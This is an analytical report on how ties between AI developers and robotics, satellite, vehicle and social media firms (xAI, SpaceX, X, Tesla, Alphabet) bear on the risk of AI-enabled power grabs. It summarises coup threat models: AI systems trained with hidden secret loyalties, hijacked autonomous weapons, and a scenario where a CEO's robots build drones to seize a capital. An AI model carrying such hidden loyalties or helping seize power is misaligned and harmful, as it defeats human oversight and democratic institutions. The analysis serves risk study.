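# Cross-holdings between frontier AI developers and robotics, satellite, vehicle and social media companies

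## Why might a lead in AI not be enough to gain power?

A frontier AI developer trains AI models that are at or near the best available at the time. Some of these developers belong to larger groups of companies. Elon Musk's SpaceX, for example, makes rockets and satellites and also owns the AI developer xAI and the social media platform X. A cross-holding is any link between an AI developer and another business through ownership or common control.

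Cross-holdings matter to investors and competition authorities for commercial reasons. They also bear on the worry that a small group could use advanced AI to take political power illegitimately, usually called an AI-enabled power grab. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes such grabs as the use of AI to seize control over existing institutions, most obviously a national government.

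Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a lead in AI could be enough to seize power. Even dictators need soldiers and civil servants to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. AI systems good enough to replace them could answer to one person. A chief executive could also have AI systems trained with a secret loyalty that stayed hidden until they were running inside an army, or could keep the best hacking and weapons-design abilities for a few insiders. The argument assumes AI far more capable than any that existed when the paper was written. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use AI internally, raises the same concern that an AI-enabled coup might take very few human conspirators, while a traditional one takes many.

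There is an obvious reply. An AI model is software in a data centre, and software cannot occupy a parliament. Even 80,000 Hours, which ranks the problem among the world's most pressing, concedes that very good AI does not automatically put anyone in charge of key institutions. Spelled out, the reply is the bottleneck argument:

1. Taking power requires physical means and an audience.
2. AI developers lack both.
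3. Both are slow to build.
4. Other people would notice the building and put a stop to it.

If all of that is true, no lead in AI, however big, can soon become real-world power. The steps in this argument come from different writers, some of whom reject the conclusion. Developers supposedly face two gaps. The physical gap is a shortage of the machines, production capacity and communications they would need to act in the physical world. The distribution gap is the lack of a channel that reaches and influences large numbers of people. A developer with ownership ties to a robot maker or a social network might already have partly filled one of these gaps.

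### What it takes to seize a country

Ordinary coups, without AI, need both force and a way to reach an audience. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers caught up in a coup mostly want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side. So the plotters try to convince the armed forces that the coup has already won. They capture a radio station to announce their victory and occupy a few important buildings to make the announcement believable. If nobody contradicts them, the claim becomes more believable, and by then opposing the new rulers looks dangerous even to soldiers who dislike them.

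This is why the force can be small. Davidson's example is a tenth of an army prevailing over the rest, because the other soldiers cannot tell what their colleagues think. The same tenth without the radio station would just be a mutiny. Nor does winning the first day settle the matter. Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana after which the military handed power back, because too many parts of society would not cooperate. (He thinks that powerful AI could change this too, by doing the work of the people who refuse.)

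The first step of the argument looks sound for military coups, though according to Forethought, coups have historically needed only a few battalions. The officer corps is the first audience that matters.

*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) distinguishes five kinds of power. Economic power works through markets and supply chains, and authoritative power rests on consent. Two kinds are informational: epistemic power (research, databases) and narrative power (media, social platforms). Physical power means armies, police and control over critical infrastructure. According to the paper, AI's most obvious power at present is epistemic and narrative. That leaves AI developers far from having the physical power that decides who controls the capital city.

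Some routes to power avoid this bottleneck. A head of state who dismantles the courts from the inside already has a state to work with. Forethought also describes plotters who hack an army's autonomous weapons, or who have built a secret loyalty into them beforehand. In these cases the government has already supplied the hardware, so the bottleneck argument carries little weight. But hacking and secret loyalties only become viable routes once an army has widely deployed fully autonomous systems. The argument applies most strongly to a company that has to supply its own force, because its prospects then depend heavily on which machines it owns.

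### What AI developers have and what they lack

The claim that developers lack the means has support from inside the industry. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the frontier developer Anthropic, ranks the actors who might use AI to seize power. He admits that it is awkward for him to include AI companies. He puts them last, behind the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres. He writes that AI companies mainly lack "the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state", so much of what an AI autocracy would need would be illegal for them to build, or at least "exceedingly suspicious".

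Legitimacy is harder for a company to acquire than a satellite network, which it can buy. Neither a purchase nor a cross-holding gives a company the general presumption that people ought to obey it.

On audience, however, Amodei does not support the bottleneck argument. In the same passage he notes that some AI companies are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users, and he thinks the companies could use their products to "brainwash" those users. His claim about persuasion is conjecture, but the companies do have the users, which makes it hard to maintain that the largest developers have no audience. A chatbot may still lack the quality that made the radio station worth capturing. Everyone who hears a broadcast knows that others are hearing it too, whereas a conversation with a chatbot is private. A social media platform is closer to the radio station in this respect.

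Amodei also answers the objection that AI has no body. He is discussing AI systems that act against human wishes, but his answer also applies to an executive giving orders. AI could take control of existing robotic infrastructure, such as self-driving cars, or it could speed up robotics research and build a fleet. The first option would be even easier for an executive who owns the cars, since they would not need to be hacked. Amodei adds that people already do many things on behalf of people they have never met. He suggests that companies might publicly commit not to build or stockpile military hardware privately. As worded, that commitment would not cover the civilian cars, satellites and general-purpose robots that make up the cross-holdings.

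*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that drew on 272 experts, includes the argument that actors with more capital than they can usefully reinvest tend to put it into physical assets such as real estate and mining. Concentrated AI wealth would then spread beyond the digital sector. This argument is about stores of value and rising prices, and owning mines is far from having military power. But it suggests that a company short of physical assets might not stay short of them if it can afford to buy them, and buying an existing factory is quicker than building one.

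### How long physical things take

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about how soon AI systems could have their own robots, mines and factories and be able to keep running and growing if every human died. Cotra works at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Lee is a journalist who writes about robotics. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20% chance it never happens.

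Lee's main reason is his experience of how slowly working robots spread. Six years before the conversation, he went to see the sidewalk delivery robots of a company named Starship (unrelated to SpaceX's rocket). They worked and seemed useful, and he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots are still not everywhere. He cannot say exactly why, but he suspects a mixture of reliability, repair work and thin margins. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has working technology, but he thinks it will still need years to expand because factories and regulatory approvals take time. For humanoid robots, general-purpose machines of roughly human shape, he expects 10 to 20 years between a fully capable prototype and a hundred million or more cheap, repairable units, and he does not think that prototype exists yet.

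Cotra replies that robot bodies may be better than they look. Manufacturers already make thousands of humanoid robots, and she leans towards thinking that weak AI is what keeps them from being useful. If she is right, better AI would very quickly make existing robots more valuable, and whoever owned a stock of them would gain most. Lee doubts this, pointing to the human hand's many touch sensors and to robots that wear out after days of work, while a human body lasts for decades.

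Neither of them is talking about coups, and Lee's forecast does not apply to that subject. A coup needs enough force to hold a few buildings in one capital while everybody else hesitates, whereas an AI civilisation without humans would need machines to do all the physical work, including mining. Lee also grants that AI could in theory run a society through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything, although he hopes that people would not put up with it. His general observation that physical projects are capital-intensive and take longer than people expect does apply to coups. It is a good reason to doubt that a developer could build a robot workforce in a year, but a much weaker one if the developer's sister company started building that workforce ten years ago.

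The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will affect society quickly. Their original essay, in a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, separates intelligence into "capability and power". They restated their thesis in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They write that a long causal chain links an increase in AI capability to its effect on society, and that both benefits and risks arrive when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it. Many of the limits on AI's power are external to the systems, so an AI does not remove them by improving its own design.

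A review in Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars recommend each other's work, uses law firms to illustrate three stages of AI progress. Creating a new language model is invention, turning it into a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool en masse is diffusion. Most of AI's progress so far has been invention. On this view, the later stages remain slow even if capabilities advance quickly, so an impressive new model does not refute it.

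This is a claim about how fast an economy changes. Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument about safety, that people can keep AI under control without first solving the problem of giving it the right goals. They say a reader can coherently accept either argument without the other. Applying the economic argument to coups extends it beyond the subject they wrote it for.

Common ownership removes some, but not all, of the delay in AI diffusion that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Many of the barriers are other people's decisions, such as whether a law firm will buy an AI product or a regulator will approve it. An owner who uses AI in his own factories doesn't have to persuade a customer, but he still needs regulatory approval and has to wait for construction to finish.

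### Whether anyone would notice

Forethought accepts that the last step of the argument holds today. It describes building a serious military force as "inherently slow and visible", because the work takes many people a long time, and others would notice a private army and shut it down long before it could challenge a national one.

Davidson and his colleagues then argue that advanced AI could change this. One developer's AI systems might do more military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. Once AI can do physical work as well, machines could design and manufacture weapons without human staff, so nobody could blow the whistle. In their illustration, a company's AI systems take over AI development completely, and progress accelerates. The systems automate other mental work, then physical work, and replace all the company's employees. The company takes in trillions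 of dollars and builds a huge base of factories and general-purpose robots. The government, worried about monopoly, tries to break it up. The chief executive orders the robots to manufacture an army of tiny drones, which neutralise key officials. He declares himself acting head of state while thousands more drones patrol the capital.

The scenario is an illustration, with no probability attached. It requires years of invention to happen within months. It also requires what Forethought elsewhere calls an industrial explosion, which is very fast physical growth once robots and automated factories can build more of themselves. A reader who finds these assumptions implausible can reject the whole scenario.

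Forethought classifies this story as a "rapid, secret build-out", yet little in it is secret. The factories are legal, profitable and visible to everyone. The government does act against the company, but too late, because converting the factories to make weapons takes less time than an antitrust case. This part of the story does not depend on its exotic elements. The visibility of a build-up therefore protects well against a private army, but much less against capacity with a respectable civilian use. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises a similar worry about companies that use a temporary lead to secure minerals, power sites or solar farms in space before others see their importance.

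The main obstacle today is employees. A car or rocket factory has thousands of them, and many would have to help carry out an order to make weapons for use against the government. The chief executive in the scenario does not face this obstacle because the company has no employees left.

### Complementary assets

Economists have a well-developed account of why the best technology often fails to win, and the standard source is David Teece's 1986 paper "Profiting from Technological Innovation". *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of that paper, explains that know-how almost never earns money by itself. A company also needs complementary assets, such as competitive manufacturing, marketing and after-sales support.

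Teece's opening example is the CAT scanner, which builds up cross-sectional images of the body. Godfrey Hounsfield, an engineer at the British company EMI, did the research behind it in the late 1960s, and Teece ranks the scanner as the greatest advance in radiology since the discovery of X-rays. EMI brought it to the United States in 1973. Within six years the company had lost its market lead, and by the eighth year it had left the business. Later entrants took over the market without having invented the scanner.

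Teece argues that whether an inventor profits depends largely on how easily others can copy the technology. If copying is easy, success depends on access to the complementary assets, and whoever already has them is well placed. If a strong patent or a well-kept secret makes copying hard, the inventor has time to buy or build the assets it lacks.

If Teece's argument is applied to AI, people who disagree about how long a lead will last should also disagree about how much physical assets and audiences matter, which the bottleneck argument tends to hide. Someone who expects rivals to catch up with any leading model within months should think these matter a lot, because the leader won't have time to acquire them. Someone who expects a runaway lead should think they matter less, because the leader will have the time and money to do so. The analogy is limited because Teece writes about profit,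 which comes from customers who choose to pay, while a seizure of power has no willing customers.

He also sorts the assets by how closely they fit the innovation. Generic assets, such as the equipment that makes running shoes, need no tailoring. With specialised assets, either the innovation depends on the asset or the asset depends on the innovation. With cospecialised assets, each depends on the other, as Mazda's rotary engine and the repair shops equipped to service it did. A contract may well be enough for generic assets. For the other two kinds, a contract is risky because somebody has to invest in equipment that becomes worthless if the relationship breaks down, so the innovator may be wiser to own the asset.

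### Kinds of tie and four tests

An AI developer can use another company's robots or satellites through several kinds of ties, which differ in who controls the equipment.

| Tie | What it is | Who directs the asset |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary | A company that the developer or its parent owns or controls | The parent's leadership, within the law |
| Minority stake | A shareholding too small for control | The other company's own leadership, whom the investor can lobby |
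| Shared controller | Two separate companies with the same controlling owner or chief executive | The same person, who has to answer to two sets of shareholders |
| Supply contract | An agreement to provide goods or services for payment | The supplier, within the terms of the contract |

The table includes supply contracts, which are not cross-holdings, because they are the alternative to ownership. If a developer could simply rent the robots, owning them would add little. Renting is often fine for commercial purposes, but the supplier can refuse to provide robots for a power grab.

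Ownership alone does not make an asset useful to someone seizing power, so every holding has to face four tests.

- Is there enough of it? The answer depends on the purpose. One radio station may be plenty, while a self-sufficient robot economy would need millions of machines.
- Does it suit the purpose? Machines for one job are often useless for another.
- Can the same people command it? The person who directs the AI must also be able to direct the asset, in practice as well as on the organisation chart.
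- Does it work without others' consent? Suppliers, regulators, staff and customers may all be able to switch it off.

*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) argues that controlling one bottleneck in the chip industry does not end dependence elsewhere. The United States hosts many of the leading design, software and cloud companies but still relies heavily on Asia for fabrication and memory. How much such reliance hurts depends partly on how long it would take to build a replacement.

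Suppose an AI developer buys the company behind Lee's delivery robots outright and wants to use them to hold a government building for a day. There might be enough robots, since a coup can succeed with a small force, but they are wheeled boxes that travel at four miles an hour and cannot detain anyone. Command is fairly secure because the developer owns the company, although an engineer who received a strange instruction might question it. The developer has no hope of keeping the consent it needs, because the robots depend on people to repair them and on a city that tolerates them on its pavements. The mayor could send a few vans to collect them and end the operation within a morning. If the developer instead wants to watch who enters and leaves the building, and the robots carry cameras, they suit the purpose rather well, but the mayor could still remove them.

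## How did xAI, X, SpaceX and Tesla come to be tied together?

At the start of 2025, Tesla, SpaceX, X and xAI were separate companies that Elon Musk ran or controlled. Tesla made electric cars and batteries and was developing a humanoid robot. SpaceX launched rockets and sold internet access through its Starlink satellites. Musk had bought X, formerly called Twitter, in 2022, and a year later he founded xAI, whose models are called Grok. By February 2026 SpaceX owned xAI and X, and by the autumn it was discussing a merger with Tesla. As of 4 December 2026 the two companies had not signed an agreement, so Tesla remains a separate public company, and its cars and robots do not belong to SpaceX.

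### Three private companies become one

xAI bought X on 28 March 2025 and paid in its own shares. Musk announced that the deal valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion, after deducting $12 billion of X's debt. X's investors became investors in xAI, and X became its subsidiary, but the same man was in charge of both before and after. In SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for its stock market listing, the company accounts for the purchase as one between "entities under common control". It also calls X a "foundational distribution and data engine" for AI. Put less grandly, X's users write material that Grok can draw on, and they are a ready-made audience for Grok.

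Tesla invested next, putting about $2 billion into xAI in January 2026 for a minority stake. SpaceX bought xAI within weeks, and Tesla's stake was converted into nearly 19 million SpaceX shares, according to Invezz's *Inside SpaceX's IPO filing* (2026). SpaceX has about 13 billion shares, so Tesla owns roughly 0.15% of the company, too little to control its operations. At the $135 a share that SpaceX later asked in its public offering, the stake was worth a little over $2.5 billion, compared with the $2 billion or so Tesla had invested a few months earlier.

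SpaceX's purchase of xAI, another all-stock deal, took effect on 2 February 2026. It valued the two companies together at about $1.25 trillion, roughly $1 trillion for SpaceX and $250 billion for xAI. xAI's shareholders became shareholders in SpaceX. Because X was part of xAI, SpaceX now had rockets, satellites, a frontier AI developer and a social network. Musk was again on both sides of the deal and again stayed in charge.

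SpaceX's purchase of xAI complicates the third step of the bottleneck argument, that physical means are slow to build. SpaceX's were slow to build, since the company dates from 2002, but one transaction put xAI's models in the same company as a working satellite network when xAI was less than three years old. A defender of the argument can fairly reply that xAI did not gain these means through a lead in AI, and that SpaceX bought it because one man controlled both companies. The deal is evidence that a common owner can skip the building stage, but it is little evidence about a developer without such an owner, such as Anthropic.

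No public shareholders voted on either merger, because X, xAI and SpaceX were all private at the time. SpaceX filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 April, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 12 June. The prospectus offered 555,555,555 new shares at an expected $135 each, which would raise $75 billion and value the whole company at about $1.77 trillion.

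The listing raised a large sum but changed the ownership of SpaceX little. The new shares amount to about 4% of the company and carry less than 1% of the votes, because most of Musk's shares have ten votes each. SpaceX now has to publish its accounts, and its shares have a daily market price. A company with a market price can buy another public company by offering its own shares, and both sets of shareholders can see roughly what they are getting.

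### The talks with Tesla

On SpaceX's quarterly results call on 20 October 2026, Musk confirmed that the boards of SpaceX and Tesla had each set up a special committee to consider a merger. These committees consist of independent directors who negotiate in place of people with a conflict of interest, such as Musk. He called the arrangement "an odd kabuki dance" and told investors that he could not be in the room.

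Musk runs both companies, and his unequal stakes in them add to his conflict of interest. He owns 48% of SpaceX's stock, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Behind Elon Musk’s plans for a mega-merger of SpaceX and Tesla*, and nearly a fifth of Tesla's. If SpaceX pays too much for Tesla, its shareholders lose what Tesla's shareholders gain. Because Musk owns a much larger share of SpaceX, he has a personal reason to want a low price, although he also needs Tesla's shareholders to accept it.

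The committees did not change who owns anything, but they are a sign that the talks are serious. An earlier sign came on 29 September, when Tesla signed $30 billion of credit agreements. *SpaceX and Tesla, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that these agreements allow for a merger with a company Musk controls, on the condition of two investment-grade credit ratings for 90 days. The clause suggests that Tesla was preparing for a possible merger three weeks before Musk told the public. It does not show that anyone had decided on a deal, because cautious lenders might want such a clause whenever a merger is rumoured.

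The Wall Street Journal reported on 29 November that Tesla and SpaceX might agree on an all-stock merger before the end of the year or shortly after, though the talks could still drag on, according to a summary in Freedom Bunker's *Biggest Deal In History?* (2026). Some of those involved had hoped to finish before Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December. At the meeting, Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, who leads its committee, told shareholders that the talks were making progress, but that "we have not yet reached agreement and we cannot guarantee that we will", as *Tesla, SpaceX yet to agree on mega merger* (2026) reports. EconoTimes' *SpaceX, Tesla Shares Rise on Report of Possible Year-End Agreement* (2026) notes that the companies' official filings disclose the committees but no definitive agreement, price or closing date.

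The main unsettled term is the exchange ratio, the number of SpaceX shares each Tesla share would be exchanged for. On 27 November Tesla closed at $400 and SpaceX at around $133, so a Tesla share was worth about three SpaceX shares. Investors and advisers quoted by the Journal think Tesla's shareholders will want a premium of roughly 20% or more, which would raise the ratio to about 3.6 or higher.

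Tesla had 3.75 billion shares in January 2026, according to its *Annual Report on Form 10-K for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* (2026). To buy Tesla at a ratio of 3.6 SpaceX shares per Tesla share, SpaceX would have to issue about 13.5 billion new shares, slightly more than it had in total after its listing. Tesla's current shareholders would own about half of the combined company. Musk would still keep more than half of the votes, according to the Barclays analyst Dan Levy, because his ten-vote shares would survive the merger.

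Several groups still have to agree:

| Who | What the merger needs from them | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The two special committees | Agreed terms, including the exchange ratio | Still negotiating |
| Musk | Approval as SpaceX's controlling shareholder | Publicly in favour, but outside the talks |
| SpaceX's shareholders | A vote to approve so large an issue of new shares | Musk has enough votes to decide it |
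| Tesla's shareholders | Votes in favour from more than half of all shares | No merger vote on the December agenda |
| Regulators | Clearance, with China and the EU likely to look hard | No agreed deal to review |
| Tesla's lenders | Two investment-grade credit ratings for 90 days | Consent written into the September agreements |

The Tesla vote is the hardest of these to predict. The merger needs a majority of all existing shares, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. If Musk votes his fifth in favour, he needs another 30% of all shares from the other shareholders, who hold 80%. That is fewer than four in ten of their shares if they all vote, but almost two-thirds of the shares voted if only 60% of their shares take part. The merger could therefore fail even if many Tesla shareholders like it.

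This is the first merger in the sequence that people outside Musk's control can block by voting. Many analysts still expect it to happen eventually, and one broker, CLSA, calls it "almost inevitable". Musk was more cautious in October, saying that to call a merger a certainty "would be overstating it".

Governments have security reasons to object to a merger of Tesla and SpaceX. SpaceX holds American defence contracts, and China is one of Tesla's biggest markets. Eric Talley, who teaches corporate law at Columbia, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials might fear surveillance by Tesla's cars if SpaceX owned Tesla. He thinks European governments might be wary of an even larger SpaceX, given how much Ukraine's forces rely on its satellites. If regulators act on these worries, that will give some support to the last step of the bottleneck argument, which says that other people will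 notice a build-up and stop it. But their powers are uneven, since a Chinese regulator can severely disrupt Tesla's business in China but can do much less to a rocket launch site in Texas.

### Rescue or strategy?

SpaceX's official reason for buying xAI is to put data centres in space. SpaceX (2026) said in the first public version of its listing documents that its reusable rockets and satellite factories could put large numbers of AI computing satellites into orbit quickly and cheaply. Each satellite would carry AI chips, run on solar power and radiate its heat into space. This would avoid the electricity shortage that delays data centres on the ground. The company expects to start launching the satellites in 2028 at the earliest.

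Part of Musk's pay depends on SpaceX building data centres in space. In March 2026 SpaceX replaced a share award he had received from xAI with 302 million restricted SpaceX shares. He keeps them only if SpaceX both reaches a series of market values and completes data centres beyond Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. The company describes its existing training cluster in and around Memphis as gigawatt-scale, and 100 terawatts is 100,000 gigawatts. The target reflects Musk's ambitions, but it is too remote to be much help in predicting what SpaceX will have in orbit by 2030. Musk can already vote the shares while the conditions remain unmet.

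SpaceX launches satellites for paying customers, so xAI could have hired it instead of merging with it. Teece's case for owning specialised assets provides a reasonable argument for the merger, since satellites designed around one company's AI might be of little use to anyone else. The official reason is therefore coherent, but it doesn't explain why the merger had to happen in February 2026, two years or more before the first launch.

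The sceptics' simpler explanation is that xAI needed the money. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026), published two days after the merger, describes xAI as a company with billions of dollars of debt, well-funded rivals and little revenue, much of which came from Musk's other businesses. xAI was also in trouble with regulators after its chatbot spread sexualised images. SpaceX, by contrast, had government contracts, a growing satellite business and few credible competitors.

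The accounts that SpaceX published later mostly support this. Because Musk controlled all the companies throughout, SpaceX had to restate its past results as if xAI and X had always belonged to it, so the 2025 figures cover a year in which it did not yet own either. On that basis the group lost $4.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $18.67 billion. Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* (2026) gives more detail:

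- The AI business, which includes X, lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and another $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026.
- Of the $10.1 billion that the group invested in equipment and buildings in that quarter, $7.72 billion went on AI.
- The group's cash fell from $24.75 billion to $15.85 billion in the same three months.
- Its debt stood at $29.1 billion.

SpaceX also guarantees three leases under which an xAI subsidiary rents computing equipment from Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm whose founder sits on SpaceX's board. Payments over the full term of the leases total about $20.2 billion. Backing from a company with a profitable satellite business gave xAI's creditors more reason to expect repayment, whatever xAI's own prospects were.

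"Rescue" may still be too strong a word, because other AI developers lose billions and keep finding investors, and xAI might have done so as well. The business has also improved. SpaceX's results for the third quarter of 2026 beat Wall Street's estimates in every division, including AI, where part of the income comes from renting computing power to other AI companies. Both explanations could also be true, since Musk could sincerely want data centres in orbit and also have an expensive AI company that he didn't want to fund from outside. Which motive came first hardly matters to anyone worried about the concentration of power, because one company now owns both the satellites and the AI.

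In October Musk gave several reasons for the proposed Tesla merger: AI software, robotics, orbital data centres and Terafab, a chip-making venture that the two companies share. Levy calls the merger an "AI vertical integration play", meaning that one company would own every stage from the computers to the machines that use them. Tesla's cars and robots could run on SpaceX's AI and computing power. The cars could connect through Starlink, and xAI's software could help manage a fleet of driverless taxis. In return, SpaceX's data centres might use Tesla's solar products.

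Sceptics point to Tesla's falling car sales. The company delivered just over 486,000 vehicles in the third quarter of 2026, down from 497,000 a year earlier. Chinese competition and the end of the American tax credit for electric cars have hurt it. Karl Brauer, an analyst at the car-shopping site iSeeCars, told the Los Angeles Times that Musk needs something forward-looking for Tesla, "and selling more electric cars isn't it". A merger would give Tesla more room to spend billions on self-driving technology while its older business stagnates.

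The sales figures alone are weak evidence for this. Sales fell by only about 2%, and the earlier quarter was probably unusually good because American buyers rushed to claim the tax credit before it expired. Share prices support the sceptical reading slightly better. Between Musk's confirmation of the talks and the December meeting, Tesla's shares rose by nearly 14% while SpaceX's fell by about 6%. Investors seem to expect SpaceX's shareholders to pay a premium for Tesla, although many other things could have moved the two share prices in those six weeks.

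Talley suggests a more mundane motive for merging SpaceX and Tesla, which is to stop investors in each from worrying about which one will get Musk's next exciting project. Musk has been running both companies, and their work increasingly overlaps. SpaceX's charter gives up the company's claim to certain business opportunities that come to its directors, so Musk could take such an opportunity to Tesla without owing SpaceX anything.

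How much the companies already share is less clear than Musk's descriptions suggest. Besides Terafab, they have a joint project called Macrohard, which aims to create a software company operated entirely by AI. Electrek's *SpaceX S-1 reveals Tesla’s Terafab deal is far from done* (2026) reports that SpaceX described both projects in a May filing as in "very early stages", with no binding commitments and no agreement on money or intellectual property. Terafab, at least, had progressed by October, when the two companies were jointly developing a $17 billion chip plant in Texas. Until a merger closes, Tesla's directors owe their duties to Tesla's shareholders and would have to justify handing its robots or factories to SpaceX on better terms than an unrelated company would get.

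## What do Alphabet, Meta and other AI developers hold?

Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns an AI laboratory, a video platform, the operating system on most of the world's phones and a driverless-taxi company. It bought or started nearly all of them years before chatbots became popular, so it didn't need a merger to bring them together. Meta owns some of the largest social platforms but few machines. Amazon owns many machines, and the Chinese companies Xiaomi and ByteDance have their own combinations of such businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the leading AI developers but own very little of this kind.

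### What Alphabet controls

Google DeepMind develops the Gemini models. Google formed it in 2023 by combining DeepMind, a London laboratory it had bought in 2014, with its own research group, Google Brain. Google has also owned YouTube since 2006. Neither Google DeepMind nor YouTube has outside shareholders of its own, so Google's executives can put a DeepMind model into YouTube whenever they think it is ready. They have done so with Veo, which generates video clips for people who post on the site.

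Google owns the Android operating system, but Samsung, Xiaomi and other manufacturers make most of the phones that run it. Anyone may use the basic Android code without permission, and phone makers in China do so without Google's apps. Elsewhere, Google's control comes mainly from the apps and background services that it licenses to manufacturers and can update itself. Google also distributes Gemini this way, so it has a good deal of influence over phones that other companies make.

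Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, is a separate business within Other Bets, Alphabet's division for businesses outside Google. Other Bets had revenue of $372 million and an operating loss of $2.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown* (2026). In February 2026 Waymo announced that it had raised $16 billion from Alphabet, which kept its majority stake, and from outside investors including Dragoneer, DST Global and Sequoia.

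Alphabet's second-quarter report to investors, *Form 10-Q* (2026), shows that the company raised about $3.8 billion from outside investors in the first half of the year by selling interests in subsidiaries it still controls. Much of that was probably for Waymo, since $3.2 billion arrived in the quarter of Waymo's announcement. The outside investors can't overrule Alphabet, but if Waymo lent its cars to another part of the group for free, its managers would have to explain the decision to them.

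Alphabet also owns Wing, which delivers small packages by drone, and Intrinsic, which writes software for industrial robots. DeepMind makes versions of Gemini that control robots, mostly ones that other companies build. Google used to own Boston Dynamics, a robot maker that it bought in 2013 and agreed to sell to the Japanese investor SoftBank in 2017.

Google also gave up its satellite business. It bought Skybox, a maker of imaging satellites, in 2014 and sold it in 2017 to Planet Labs, which photographs the Earth from orbit, in return for Planet shares. Alphabet still had Planet shares worth $578 million at the end of September 2026, according to AktienCheck's *Alphabet hat 95 Prozent seines Aktiendepots in SpaceX*, along with $526 million of shares in AST SpaceMobile, which is building a satellite network for ordinary mobile phones. In November 2025 Google announced Project Suncatcher,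 a research project to run its AI chips on solar-powered satellites, and said that it planned to launch two prototypes with Planet by early 2027. The project therefore depends on a company in which Google is only a minority shareholder.

Alphabet is about to give up control of another of its networks. In March 2026 it agreed to move GFiber, its wholly owned home internet provider, into a new company in exchange for $1.5 billion in cash, a $2.0 billion loan note and 49.99% of the new company's shares. The deal should close late in 2026. Alphabet will then stop counting GFiber as a subsidiary, because it will no longer control the business.

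Giving up Boston Dynamics, Skybox and GFiber made commercial sense, but a company collecting physical means for a power grab would be unlikely to have given them up. This is weak evidence about the future, since Alphabet made the first two decisions before AI could do much with a robot. The decisions do suggest that a list of past and present holdings overstates what Alphabet can direct today. Alphabet has recently been expanding into energy. In the same month as the GFiber agreement, it paid $5.9 billion for Intersect, a developer of renewable power, to help supply its data centres.

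### Alphabet's stake in SpaceX

Google first invested in SpaceX in 2015, when it and the fund manager Fidelity together put in $1 billion. At the time, this was an investment in rockets and satellites. When SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, Google became a part-owner of one of Gemini's direct competitors. Google could not have prevented the purchase, because Musk had voting control of SpaceX.

Google owned 6.11% of SpaceX at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Poised for $100 Billion Windfall on SpaceX Investment* (2026). SpaceX then issued new shares to pay for xAI, and more in its stock market listing, which reduced Google's stake. The 555 million shares Alphabet held on 30 September come to a little over 4% of the company.

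Alphabet's share of the votes is much smaller. It has Class A shares, which carry one vote each, and in the summer it owned 7.2% of that class, according to the German market report *Alphabet-Aktie tiefer*. That implies about 7.7 billion Class A shares. SpaceX has roughly 13 billion shares in total, so more than 5 billion must be Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. On these figures, Alphabet has less than 1% of the votes. The Class B shareholders can also elect a majority of the board, according to SpaceX's prospectus, so the Class A shareholders couldn't replace most of the directors even if they all voted together.

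Alphabet has made money from its shareholdings, at least on paper. It recorded gains of $99.0 billion on them in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice the $40.8 billion operating profit from all its own businesses. Most of the gains came from SpaceX and one unlisted company. SpaceX's share price then fell, and Alphabet recorded a loss of $8.7 billion on its investments in the third quarter. At SpaceX's closing price of about $133 on 27 November, Alphabet's stake in the company was worth roughly $74 billion.

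When the second quarter ended, short-term restrictions prevented Alphabet from selling $80.0 billion of the shares, and restrictions on another $14.1 billion ran into the third quarter of 2027. Once Alphabet can sell, the proceeds could pay for a very large number of satellites or robots, but it would still have to wait for someone to build them, which is the third step of the bottleneck argument.

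Alphabet has also had access to information through SpaceX's board. Donald Harrison, a senior Google executive, has been a director since February 2015, according to Business Reporter's *IPO-bound SpaceX's board is stacked with Musk empire loyalists*. Directors see plans and figures that ordinary shareholders don't, but they owe the company a duty of loyalty, so Harrison may not pass SpaceX's secrets to Google for Google's benefit. The other directors can also discuss AI without him. A seat like this is therefore much more useful for understanding SpaceX's strategy than for copying its next AI model. SpaceX's board reviewed whether Harrison's Google ties compromised his independence and still classed him as independent.

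If Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wanted SpaceX to move its satellite capacity from one country to another, he could ask Harrison to raise it, or he could complain as a customer, since Google rents computing power from SpaceX (Tesla Mag, *SpaceX pèse 95 % du portefeuille boursier de Google*, 2026). If Musk refused, Pichai could only sell the shares or take Google's business elsewhere. The stake therefore gives Google no command over SpaceX, whatever its value.

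### Google, Amazon and Anthropic

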